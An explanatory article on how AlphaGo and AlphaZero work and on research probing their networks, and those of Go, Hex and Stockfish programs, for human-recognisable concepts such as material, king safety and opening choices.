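# Learning new concepts from chess and Go AI: what has been extracted and what experts have learned

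## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero play, and what it means to learn from them

The AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo and AlphaZero. AlphaGo plays Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid and compete to surround territory. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaZero, from 2017, plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and learned all three without studying human games. Programs that play or analyse such games are usually called engines. Others include Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero for chess and KataGo for Go. The best engines now play chess and Go better than any person. It is less clear whether they contain knowledge that people lack, and whether strong players can learn and use it.

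Chess and Go both have too many possible lines of play for a program to search them all. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimate that a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, compared with about 250 and 150 in Go. That makes roughly 10^360 possible lines of play in Go, Dean (2026) estimates in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, compared with some 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A program therefore has to ignore most moves, stop searching long before the game ends, and judge the position it has reached. Chess programmers could write rules for judging positions, based on material, king safety, pawn structure and other features. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules that worked for Go, and programs had to learn from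 games how to judge positions.

### One move decision

AlphaGo learns with neural networks. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them and passes a new list to the next layer. The first layer receives the board and the last gives the answer. The numbers that a layer in between computes for a given position are called that layer's activations.

AlphaGo uses two main networks. The policy network gives every legal move a probability, a first guess at how promising the move is. The value network rates the whole position with a single number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). On its turn, AlphaGo uses both networks in a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. Each simulation has four steps.

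1. Starting from the position on the board, the program walks down the tree. At every position it takes the move with the highest sum Q + u. Q is the average result of all earlier simulations that went through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits.
2. On reaching a position at the edge of the tree, it runs the policy network once and stores the probabilities for the moves available there.
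3. It estimates how good that position is. AlphaGo averages the value network's number with the result of a rollout, a quick game to the end in which a cruder policy picks the moves.
4. It carries the estimate back up the path and updates Q and N for every move on the way.

When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits.

As an invented example, suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.50 and move B 0.05, an untried move starts at Q = 0, and u is exactly P / (1 + N). Early simulations all go to A. After 24 visits, A's average result is a mediocre 0.02 and its bonus has shrunk to 0.50 / 25 = 0.02, for a sum of 0.04. B is still untried and has a sum of 0.05, so the next simulation goes there. If that visit returns 0.20, B's sum rises to 0.225, and B will keep getting visits until its average drops. The program can therefore end up playing a move that the policy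 rated very unlikely, if the positions that follow it turn out well enough.

Silver and colleagues also show how AlphaGo chose a move in an informal game against Fan Hui, then the European champion. They list the policy's probabilities, value estimates, rollout results and visit counts for the candidate moves, and the continuation the search considered most likely. Fan Hui's reply differed from the one the search had predicted, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the predicted reply.

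### From human games to self-play

AlphaGo's training began with people. Its policy network learned to imitate human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict the expert's next move in 57% of positions it had not seen. A copy of that network then played against earlier versions of itself and shifted towards moves that led to wins; it came to beat the imitating version in more than 80% of games. The value network learned last, from 30 million positions, each out of a different self-play game. (An earlier attempt with complete human games went badly, because neighbouring positions share one result and the network memorised the games.)

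During play, though, the search drew its candidate moves from the policy trained to imitate human players, not from the stronger self-play policy. This worked better, and Silver and colleagues guess that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore relied on human games for its initial choice of moves to examine and on self-play for its estimate of who was winning.

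A successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the human games in 2017. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced a little later, applied the same approach to three games. It has one network with two outputs, policy and value, and no rollouts. The network starts with random settings and the program has only the rules. It plays both sides of a game, running 800 simulations per move in training, and keeps two things for every position: π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and z, the final result (−1, 0 or +1). Training then adjusts the network's settings θ so as to reduce

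l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the value v gets closer to the game's actual result. The second shrinks as the policy p gets closer to the search's distribution of visits. The third is a standard penalty that keeps the network's parameters small. Because search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, training the network to match the search can improve its guesses, which in turn improves the next search.

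AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion engine, after about four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

Chess players measure such gaps in Elo points. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

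E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 75 points, 10^(−75/400) is about 0.65, and E is 1 / 1.65, or about 0.61. The stronger player should therefore score about 61 points in 100 games. By the same formula, AlphaZero's 64 points out of 100 correspond to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero did not lose a game, but the many draws in top-level chess compress the Elo scale, as Silver and colleagues note.

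### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game is the standard example of a machine idea that surprised experts. The move was a shoulder hit, which ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* describes as a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to reduce the opponent's territory. Observers first took it for a mistake. Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer (15 according to ITPro) and lost the game. He had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

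DeepMind's engineers looked up the chance that a human would have played move 37 and found it was about 1 in 10,000. Dean explains that the figure comes from the policy that had learned to imitate people. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a blog post, points out that the search gives almost no bonus to a move with so small a probability under this policy, so the simulations that did pass through it must have produced very good results.

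Go players learned that the move was good in that position. It is harder to say whether there was a general idea behind it that they could apply in other games, and one move is not enough to tell.

### Concepts as directions in a network

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that it helps to solve some task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. In the paper's example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can pick out beaks on birds they have never seen. The researchers test a possible concept by trying to teach it to another agent, either a person or a program, and seeing whether that agent gets better at the task. By this standard, the right move in one memorised position is not a concept, because it doesn't help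 in other positions.

Researchers represent a concept inside a network as a vector. If a layer has 1,000 activations, each chess position is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a concept vector is a direction in that space. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiply each activation by the matching entry of the vector and add the products. For example, with three activations and the vector (1, 0, −1), a position with activations (2, 0, 1) scores 1 and one with (0, 3, 2) scores −2, so the first shows more of the concept.

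One of the co-authors, Been Kim of Google DeepMind, had worked with such vectors before, in image recognition. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports how she explained TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) in a keynote. People collect pictures of striped things, the network processes them, and the resulting activations yield a direction for "striped". A researcher can then check whether the network's answer "zebra" is sensitive to that direction. The method needs people who already have the concept and can supply examples. A concept that nobody has yet has no labelled examples, so the search for it has to start from the network's own behaviour.

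All this assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, meaning that a weighted sum of activations is enough to detect a concept. Schut and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption, but they defend it because linear methods have recovered a wide range of complex concepts from networks in several fields. They accept that they may miss concepts stored in some other way. For example, if a network marked a concept by making exactly one of two activations large, no weighted sum of the two would separate the positions that show the concept from those that don't. Finding a concept vector that works is therefore decent evidence that the network holds the concept, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

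### What machines represent and what people represent

Kim pictures the problem as two overlapping circles. One, M, stands for all the concepts and knowledge that machines represent, and the abilities these give them. The other, H, stands for the same in people. The overlap holds what both have, and each circle also has a part outside the other. She places move 37 in the machine-only part, written M−H.

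In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Kim (2023) compares the gap between humans and machines to a gap between cultures. The Korean word *jeong* names a feeling between liking and love, never romantic, that takes time to grow. An outsider has to learn a good deal about Korean life to understand the word, and looking it up is not enough. Machine concepts may be similar, with even less common ground to build on. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) conclude in *Position* that people will need new words for machine concepts.

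Chess makes the circles unusually concrete. Centuries of play and analysis give a fair idea of what belongs in H, and ratings and results show who is good. The circles plainly overlap. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could find many human chess concepts in the trained network, although it had never seen a human game. The need for new vocabulary is also less of an obstacle in chess, because grandmasters are used to learning ideas from example positions without having names for them. Schut and colleagues relied on this when they tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters.

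H changes over time, however. Professional Go players changed how they play after AlphaGo, so an idea that only a machine had in 2016 may now be known to humans too. It is unclear whether move 37 is now in H. According to AIhub's account of the 2022 keynote, the move expanded what Go players know. A year later, Kim said more cautiously that players can perhaps explain the move in hindsight, in pages of detail, but do not quite understand how to generalise it. It seems right to use the stricter standard and say that knowledge has transferred only when a person can use it in a position where the machine has not already shown the answer.

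Learning from AI models also matters to AI safety researchers. If people could learn what a very capable model knows, they might study it for its knowledge instead of deploying it, and keep making the decisions themselves. Kim adds that behaviour nobody is prepared for will probably come from M−H, the knowledge that machines have and humans lack, so shrinking that region would also help people anticipate problems.

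People cannot learn everything that makes an engine strong. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with knowledge people already have, and knowledge people do not have. They leave computing power aside and study the other two together as "superhuman knowledge". This restriction makes sense because calculation cannot be taught as a concept, and no grandmaster could learn to examine about 80,000 chess positions a second, as AlphaZero does.

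AlphaGo and AlphaZero rely surprisingly little on calculation compared with other engines. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and still lost its match to AlphaZero. AlphaGo's self-play policy, choosing moves with no search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The networks therefore contain real knowledge. But Pachi played only at the level of a good amateur, and Dean judges that pattern recognition alone does not produce superhuman play, so at least some of AlphaGo's margin over Lee Sedol must have come from search.

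The network's knowledge is hard to separate from the search, since AlphaZero's training consists largely of training the network to predict the results of its own search. A move that once took 800 simulations to find can become the network's highest-rated move before any search. This is one reason to look for concepts in the network's activations, which may encode the results of past searches in a reusable form.

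New uses of old knowledge are hard to distinguish from wholly new knowledge. Go players had a name for the shoulder hit long before AlphaGo, but they were surprised by where AlphaGo played it. Move 37 therefore looks more like a familiar idea in an unfamiliar place than an idea no human had ever had. Either kind of idea could be worth learning. But if the move worked only because of one long, exact sequence of replies, a player who studied it would learn nothing they could use in another game.

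## Measuring which human chess concepts AlphaZero learned by itself

AlphaZero taught itself chess, but it could still have learned much the same ideas as human players. Researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain tested this by looking for human chess concepts inside the network. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* presents their results and appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in PNAS in 2022. Thomas McGrath and Andrei Kapishnikov led the work, and Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author.

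Earlier studies had found human concepts in image classifiers and language models. Those networks learn from pictures that people labelled or text that people wrote, so they may have absorbed the concepts from their training data. AlphaZero learned only from the rules of chess and its own games, so if a concept like king safety appears in its network, it is presumably there because it helps to win. The researchers also had a practical reason to look, because people would struggle to follow any faithful explanation of a strong network's decisions if its internal workings bore no resemblance to human concepts.

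### Turning chess ideas into numbers

Before looking for a concept in AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues expressed it as a function that takes a chess position x and returns a number c(x). Some of these functions are trivial, such as one that returns 1 if the player to move has the bishop pair (one bishop on light squares and one on dark, usually considered an advantage) and 0 otherwise. Others return a count, such as the difference in pawns, or a score on a continuous scale.

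Many of the functions come from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine with a hand-written evaluation that combines scores for several terms. Material is the value of the pieces on the board, imbalance is a correction for particular combinations of pieces, and mobility measures how freely the pieces can move. Other terms cover king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. Doggers explains in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that a total of 0.25 means a slight advantage for White and −1.48 means a big advantage for Black. The researchers wrote another 116 functions themselves, for forks, pins, contested files, features of the pawn structure and simple facts such as whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen.

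The researchers chose the old version of Stockfish because they wanted to refer to observations in *Game Changer*, a 2019 book on AlphaZero's style by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, which had compared the two engines. Newer versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a neural network.

"King safety" in this study therefore means Stockfish 8's formula for king safety, which is cruder than a grandmaster's idea of it. If the network's assessment of a position differs from the formula's, the network may be right.

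### Fitting and scoring a probe

The tool for finding a concept is a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations that tries to reproduce c(x). The AlphaZero network has 20 blocks between the input and its two outputs, and McGrath and colleagues count each block as a layer. A block adds its own result to whatever it received:

a(d+1) = a(d) + f(a(d))

Here a(d) stands for the activations at layer d and f for the block's computation. Because of this addition, a concept computed at one layer stays readable in later layers unless later blocks overwrite or obscure it.

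The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps and saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. Each step adjusted the network on a batch of 4,096 positions. For each concept, they fitted a separate probe at every layer of every checkpoint they examined. They studied the network alone, without tree search.

The positions came from 100,000 human games, drawn at random from the ChessBase archive, with duplicate positions removed. For each position the researchers computed the concept's value and the network's activations. They then chose the probe's weights w to minimise

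(g(a) − c(x))² + λ|w|

with the squared error averaged over the training positions. For a concept on a continuous scale, the probe's output g(a) is the weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, a logistic function squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty λ|w| grows with the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them to zero, which makes the probe "sparse": it has to get by on relatively few activations. Only the probe's weights change during fitting. AlphaZero's own parameters stay as they were.

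Probes for continuous concepts trained on 100,000 positions. For yes-or-no concepts the researchers balanced the two answers, which left them with fewer examples of rare concepts, though never below 50,363. They scored each probe on up to 30,000 positions that it had not seen, using

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. Suppose three test positions have mobility scores of 0, 2 and 4, and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3. The squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average every time would give errors adding up to 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that 50%, which coin-flipping would achieve, counts as zero.

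### What a good score is worth

A probe can score well even if AlphaZero hasn't learned the concept, so the researchers checked three other explanations. The concept might be easy to read directly from the board, so they also fitted probes to the raw input. Even an untrained network might make the concept readable, because it represents the board with so many numbers, so they fitted probes to one. A probe with enough weights might fit any labels, so they also trained probes to predict random labels, and these scored zero everywhere.

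Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score has no fixed meaning without a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well some declared set of simple inputs already predicts the target, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. The probe's share of the gap is then

U = (r² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the ceiling is 1, a score of 0.6 is 56% of the way from the floor to the ceiling when the floor is 0.1, but only 11% when the floor is 0.55.

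For AlphaZero, the ceiling is 1, because every concept is a hand-written function of the position and the full input determines its value exactly. The network therefore cannot add information about the concept, only rearrange the information already in the position until a weighted sum is enough to pick the concept out. McGrath and colleagues accept this, and interpret a rise in r² as information becoming accessible to an observer who can only use linear models. A probe does not show whether the network itself uses that information.

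The baseline matters more for some concepts than for others. A piece count is a weighted sum over the board, so a linear probe could compute it directly from the input. King safety depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so a probe that predicts it well from the middle of the network is better evidence that AlphaZero has learned something.

### Where and when concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues drew a "what–when–where plot" for each concept, with training time on one axis, network depth on another and the probe's score as height. In many of these plots, the score is low at the input and in the untrained network, and it often stays low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rises steeply over the first layers and levels off, typically past layer 10. Apparently the network computes these concepts mostly in its first half. The researchers suggest that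 the later layers either select moves or compute features that their list of concepts doesn't include.

This pattern varies by concept. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the bishop pair is clearest very late in training, in middle to late layers. The score for a mate threat (the opponent could give checkmate on the next move) rises all the way through the network. Recognising such a threat requires looking one move ahead, and the later layers seem to keep refining that recognition.

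Stockfish's material score, by contrast, becomes less predictable from AlphaZero's later layers after about 100,000 training steps, when the network is already strong and still improving. Stockfish's threats score also becomes more predictable at first and then less so. Its imbalance score can be predicted from early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs.

Doggers takes the result for material as confirmation of what Sadler and Regan had seen in AlphaZero's games: the network moves towards Stockfish's evaluation of material for a while and then away from it. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that a late layer, which has to produce a move and a value, may drop intermediate results it no longer needs. The probes cannot distinguish between these explanations.

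A similar drop occurs in a chess network of a different design. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected concepts such as knight outposts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50–65% in deep ones. They conclude that the deep layers drift towards "alien" representations, though the more mundane explanation is possible here too.

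### When the probe is wrong

McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of predictions by the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network, where the probe was most accurate. In 12 of these positions, the prediction was much more favorable to White than Stockfish's score was. In all 12, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange.

The researchers' explanation is that the two engines search differently. Stockfish extends its search until an exchange of pieces is over, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for recaptures. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, and its network then has to evaluate a position in which a queen is about to be captured. The network seems to have learned a small amount of look-ahead for this purpose. This is a hypothesis based on a dozen positions that the researchers examined after the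 fact. But it shows that a probe may score below a perfect 1 partly because the network takes into account things that Stockfish's formula leaves out.

### What the pieces are worth

Probes show what someone can read from the middle of the network. To find out how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's verdict on a position, McGrath and colleagues turned the procedure round and tried to predict the network's value output v from human concepts:

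v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and +1, the same range as v. In one version, the only concepts are the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose the fitted weights were 0.2 for a pawn and 0.6 for a knight. The prediction for a player who is a knight up and two pawns down would be tanh(0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.2, a modest advantage. Dividing the knight's weight by the pawn's gives the knight's value in pawns, here 3.

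Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. AlphaZero was never told these values, but its implied values move towards them during training and are close after 128,000 steps. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), an earlier study that included several of the same researchers, estimated piece values from AlphaZero's self-play games and got 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. It warns against treating these as a gold standard, since a piece's value depends on the position and AlphaZero's games differ from human ones in variety and length.

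A second version used six of Stockfish's broader terms, scaled so that their weights are comparable. At the start of training, none of the weights differs reliably from zero. The weights for material and space are the first to differ, after 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility follow only after 8,000 steps and grow substantially from about 32,000, when probes also begin to detect these concepts well. Imbalance briefly has a tiny weight, which then falls back to almost zero, consistent with its absence from the last layer.

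Material gains most of its influence between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Its weight then levels off and falls somewhat, while king safety and mobility gain weight. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a ChessBase article with the same title as the paper, compares this with the way people learn: beginners count pieces, and stronger players learn when the count is misleading. The comparison is reasonable, but the weights only show which human terms best imitate the value output, and related terms can stand in for one another. They don't prove that the network adds up anything resembling these six quantities.

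### Looking without a list of concepts

All of this starts from concepts that people supplied. McGrath and colleagues also made a first attempt to do without them, using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The method takes a large table A of activations, none of them negative, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ W · F, with no negative entries in W or F

Each row of F is a factor, a recurring pattern of activations, and W records how strongly each factor is present. Because no values can be negative, factors cannot cancel each other out, which often makes them easier to interpret. The researchers then displayed the factors for a range of positions and tried to work out what each factor represented.

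Some factors were recognisable. According to ChessBase's article, some show threats from the opponent's pieces and others show good candidate moves for the player. McGrath described the work as a puzzle in which a factor's meaning sometimes becomes clear after some thought, but said "there are loads of factors we don't understand yet". Most of the factors in the later layers remained unexplained.

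An unexplained factor may be a concept that people lack, a familiar concept in an awkward form, or an arbitrary part of the network's computation with no particular meaning. NMF does not distinguish between these possibilities. Because a person has to recognise each factor by eye, the factors that get named will tend to match concepts that person already knew.

### Opening moves in training and in history

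The researchers also compared how AlphaZero's choice of opening moves changed during training with how human openings changed over five centuries. In chess notation, 1. e4 means that White begins by moving the king's pawn two squares, and 1. d4 is the same with the queen's pawn. White has 20 legal first moves. The variety in a player's choices can be expressed as an entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each move. Twenty equally likely moves give log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, and a player who always makes the same move has zero.

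The entropy of AlphaZero's first-move choices starts at 4.32 bits, because the untrained policy gives every first move the same probability. After a million training steps it averages 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Human play became more varied over time instead. Between 1400 and 1800, nearly every recorded game began with 1. e4, and the entropy was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, 1. d4, 1. c4 and 1. Nf3 (a knight move) had become established, and the entropy in top-level play had risen to 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

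McGrath and colleagues say it is unclear why AlphaZero's range of opening moves narrowed with experience while the human range widened. The two sets of records also differ in ways that make it hard to draw a general conclusion about machines and people. The human records begin with fairly expert players who already agreed that 1. e4 was sensible, while AlphaZero's begin with random moves. Records of human beginners who had never seen a game might also start with a wide variety of moves. In addition, the human figures describe what a whole population played, and AlphaZero's describe the probabilities that a single network assigns.

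For the first 25,000 steps of training, AlphaZero's opening choices stay close to uniform. It then quickly shifts to popular moves, and 1. e4 goes from one of twenty options to an established move within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. Black's four classical replies to 1. e4 (1…c5, 1…c6, 1…e5 and 1…e6) start with a combined 20% of the probability, which is their share of the 20 legal replies, and reach 80% by about 60,000 steps. After 1. e4 e5, AlphaZero begins to favor both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3 but soon drops 2. d4, much as a chess teacher would advise.

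This burst comes just after material has gained most of its influence on the value output, and while mobility's influence is still growing. The researchers suspect that the network needs these concepts before it can recognise a good opening. This makes sense, since an opening that gives away a pawn only looks bad to someone who values pawns. But the only evidence for the link is the timing, as no experiment held one development back to test whether the other would still occur.

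Later in training, the policy clearly favours 1. d4. This may not mean that 1. d4 is the best first move, because the training games were played quickly and included deliberate randomness to encourage exploration.

Results can also differ between training runs. The Ruy Lopez opening begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, and Black's two main replies are 3…a6 and 3…Nf6, the Berlin defence. Players long considered the Berlin slightly inferior. Kramnik used it successfully in his 2000 world championship match against Garry Kasparov, it became fashionable at the top level, and many now consider the two moves equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared the probabilities the policy gave to each reply after a million steps.

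| Training run | Berlin (3…Nf6) | 3…a6 | 3…Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Every run settled firmly on one of the two moves, and the runs split evenly between them. The researchers take the split as support for the human opinion that neither move is clearly better. Each run probably settled so firmly partly because of how AlphaZero learns. The policy guides the search and is then trained to match the search's results, so a slight early preference can grow.

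In this position, the 92.8% probability partly reflects the network's random start, so it is a weaker recommendation than it looks to anyone hoping to learn from the network. Tomašev told Doggers that he had long wondered whether chess theory would develop the same way if history started again. AlphaZero can serve as "a Petri dish" for this question because it can be retrained. So far, the retrained networks have developed in broadly similar ways, though their openings have sometimes differed.

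### What Kramnik saw

The researchers also wanted to know whether a strong player would see the same changes in AlphaZero's games. They took versions of AlphaZero from a single training run after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, and had each version play 100 games against the next. Kramnik studied some of these games before he had seen the paper's other results, so his judgement is a partly independent check on the probes.

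The version at 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000. Kramnik thought the weaker version evaluated material only crudely. It misjudged complicated positions, went into bad exchanges and lost pieces, while the stronger version valued the pieces soundly.

The version at 64,000 steps then beat the one at 32,000 with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss, a lead of about 360 Elo points. Kramnik thought these two versions differed mainly in how they judged king safety when the two sides had unequal material. The weaker version underestimated attacks that its opponent had sacrificed pieces for, and overestimated its own. He also found the stronger version somewhat better at everything.

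For the last match, the paper reports that the version at 128,000 steps had 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses. These add up to only 80 games, so either a number is wrong or some games are missing. Kramnik again singled out king safety. The strongest version was much better at judging which attacks would succeed, and could accept a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material. He saw less difference in quiet positional play and endgames.

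His account fits the measurements well. Material becomes influential between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the same period in which he saw the network learn to handle it, and king safety becomes important from 32,000 on. The agreement about king safety is more impressive, because weak players of every kind lose by losing pieces and anyone watching a 100–0 match would probably mention material.

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play, as people tend to. The researchers examined this using self-play games from two sets of openings, a "tactical" set that included the Najdorf and the King's Indian and a "positional" set that included the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined. According to Doggers, they found circumstantial evidence for Kramnik's view and said more work was needed.

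### Only concepts with a name

The study provides good evidence that a network can learn many human chess concepts without human games. It reveals little about what else the network contains, because each probe is trained to predict the value of a function, and people can only write functions for concepts they have already named. The scores flatten past layer 10, which suggests that this method misses a lot. McGrath and colleagues conclude that their concepts cover only the earlier layers and that the later ones will need new techniques.

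Training all the probes on positions from human games adds to the problem, because human concepts can be expected to work best there. If AlphaZero has ideas that matter mainly in positions people rarely reach, this data would contain few examples of them.

Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seems to find meaning in some patterns that make little sense to people. Given its strength, he suspected that the patterns were sound and that "we are missing some very important patterns in chess". He offered this as an impression and a subject for further research. Schut and colleagues took up the subject in the preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which reports their search for concepts that nobody had named.

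## The same measurements in Go, Hex and other chess networks

McGrath and colleagues examined only AlphaZero playing chess. In 2022, two American university groups ran similar probes on networks for Go and Hex, and in 2023 researchers in Reykjavik did the same for Stockfish. All of these studies found human concepts, so the result was not unique to AlphaZero. But a probe can find a concept in a network that doesn't use it to choose moves, and researchers needed other methods to address that problem.

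### Go terms from players' comments

Many Go concepts are too vague to write as a formula. *Sente*, for example, describes a general state of influence or tempo. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) instead used people's written comments on games. The comments came from the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer service that ran from 1994 to 2016 and let players submit games for review by someone stronger. The researchers collected 9,524 of these games on full-size boards, with 458,182 comments, and selected the 30 most common Go terms. For each term, they trained a linear probe to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained that term. They did the same for 60 ordinary words as a comparison. They also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board.

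They probed two networks. One was trained to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at about 1900 Elo on a Go server. The other, ELF OpenGo, was trained with reinforcement learning, much like AlphaGo Zero. A probe's score for a term is the probability that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the term above a random position whose comment doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

"Pincer", an attack on a stone that has approached a corner, scored 0.91 in both networks. "Atari", a threat to capture on the next move, scored 0.69 in the imitating network and 0.73 in ELF OpenGo. The averages for Go terms were 0.68 and 0.70, compared with 0.96 and 0.98 for the four patterns detected by rules. Much of this gap comes from the comments, because reviewers often don't mention an atari that both players can see and sometimes discuss things that never happened on the board.

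Go terms were significantly easier to predict than ordinary words, but some of the high scores may be weak evidence that the networks learned the concepts. "Pincer", "joseki" (a standard sequence of moves) and "fuseki" (the opening) tend to come up early in a game, so a probe could do well on them by recognising a nearly empty board. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms. The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, perhaps because the networks learned much the same things, or perhaps because the scores depend mostly on how people use each word.

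### Testing whether a Hex program uses its concepts

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. A basic pattern is the bridge, in which two stones have two empty cells between them and filling either cell would connect the stones. If the opponent fills one, the owner fills the other, so the connection is safe.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, looked for nine such concepts in a program trained by AlphaZero's method on a 9-by-9 board. They generated 2,500 boards for each concept, including comparison boards with the pattern's stones scattered. They also trained a second set of probes after scrambling all the cells in a fixed way, which preserves the information but destroys the geometry. They counted the original probes' accuracy as evidence only where it exceeded that of the second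 set.

They then tested how the program played. For most concepts, they built 100 boards on which it would lose unless it used the concept. In the bridge test, for example, the opponent fills one of the two cells and the program has to reply in the other. By the end of training, the program could win with each of the concepts that help a player connect stones.

It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. A player should never fill one, but the fully trained program still did so in about a quarter of the tests, and the probes also detected this concept less reliably. This is probably because a wasted move doesn't change the result when the game is already decided. Lovering and colleagues point out a problem for people hoping to learn from such programs: a program may play extremely well without relying on knowledge that is provably correct and useful to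 people.

The tree search began using concepts before the policy did, and play improved before the probes' accuracy did. This makes sense because the network learns by imitating the search. Probes worked best in the last layers for concepts that could win the game at once, and in the middle layers for concepts that would only help later. The researchers did not test whether failing to recognise a concept on a particular board led to a mistake on that board.

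### Two evaluations in one engine

Stockfish gained about 80 Elo points when it switched to a neural network in version 12. In versions that still included the old hand-written formula, researchers could compare its evaluations with the network's. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed the network and approximated both evaluations with weighted sums of human concepts.

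To estimate how much each concept contributed, they used Shapley values, which average a concept's contribution over all combinations of the other concepts. Suppose, for example, that material alone accounts for 50% of the variation in an evaluation, mobility alone for 30%, and both together for 60%. Material adds 50 percentage points when counted first and 30 when counted after mobility, so its share is the average of the two, 40. Mobility adds 30 when counted first and 10 when counted after material, so its share is 20.

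The network emphasised dynamic concepts and evaluated king safety differently from the formula. It could also detect certain threats without any search. AlphaZero's network seemed to do something similar when it predicted the capture of a queen, although it was designed and trained differently.

### Concepts that a network contains but may not use

A concept that can be read from a network need not affect its moves, because the network may compute it for another purpose or pass it along from the input. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson measured the size of this problem. They trained several versions of Stockfish's network, each without any positions that showed a particular concept. For example, one version's training data had no positions in which only one player had the bishop pair. Each version then played 9,000 games against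 a network trained on the full data.

| Concept removed from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has the bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one player has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one player has two knights | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

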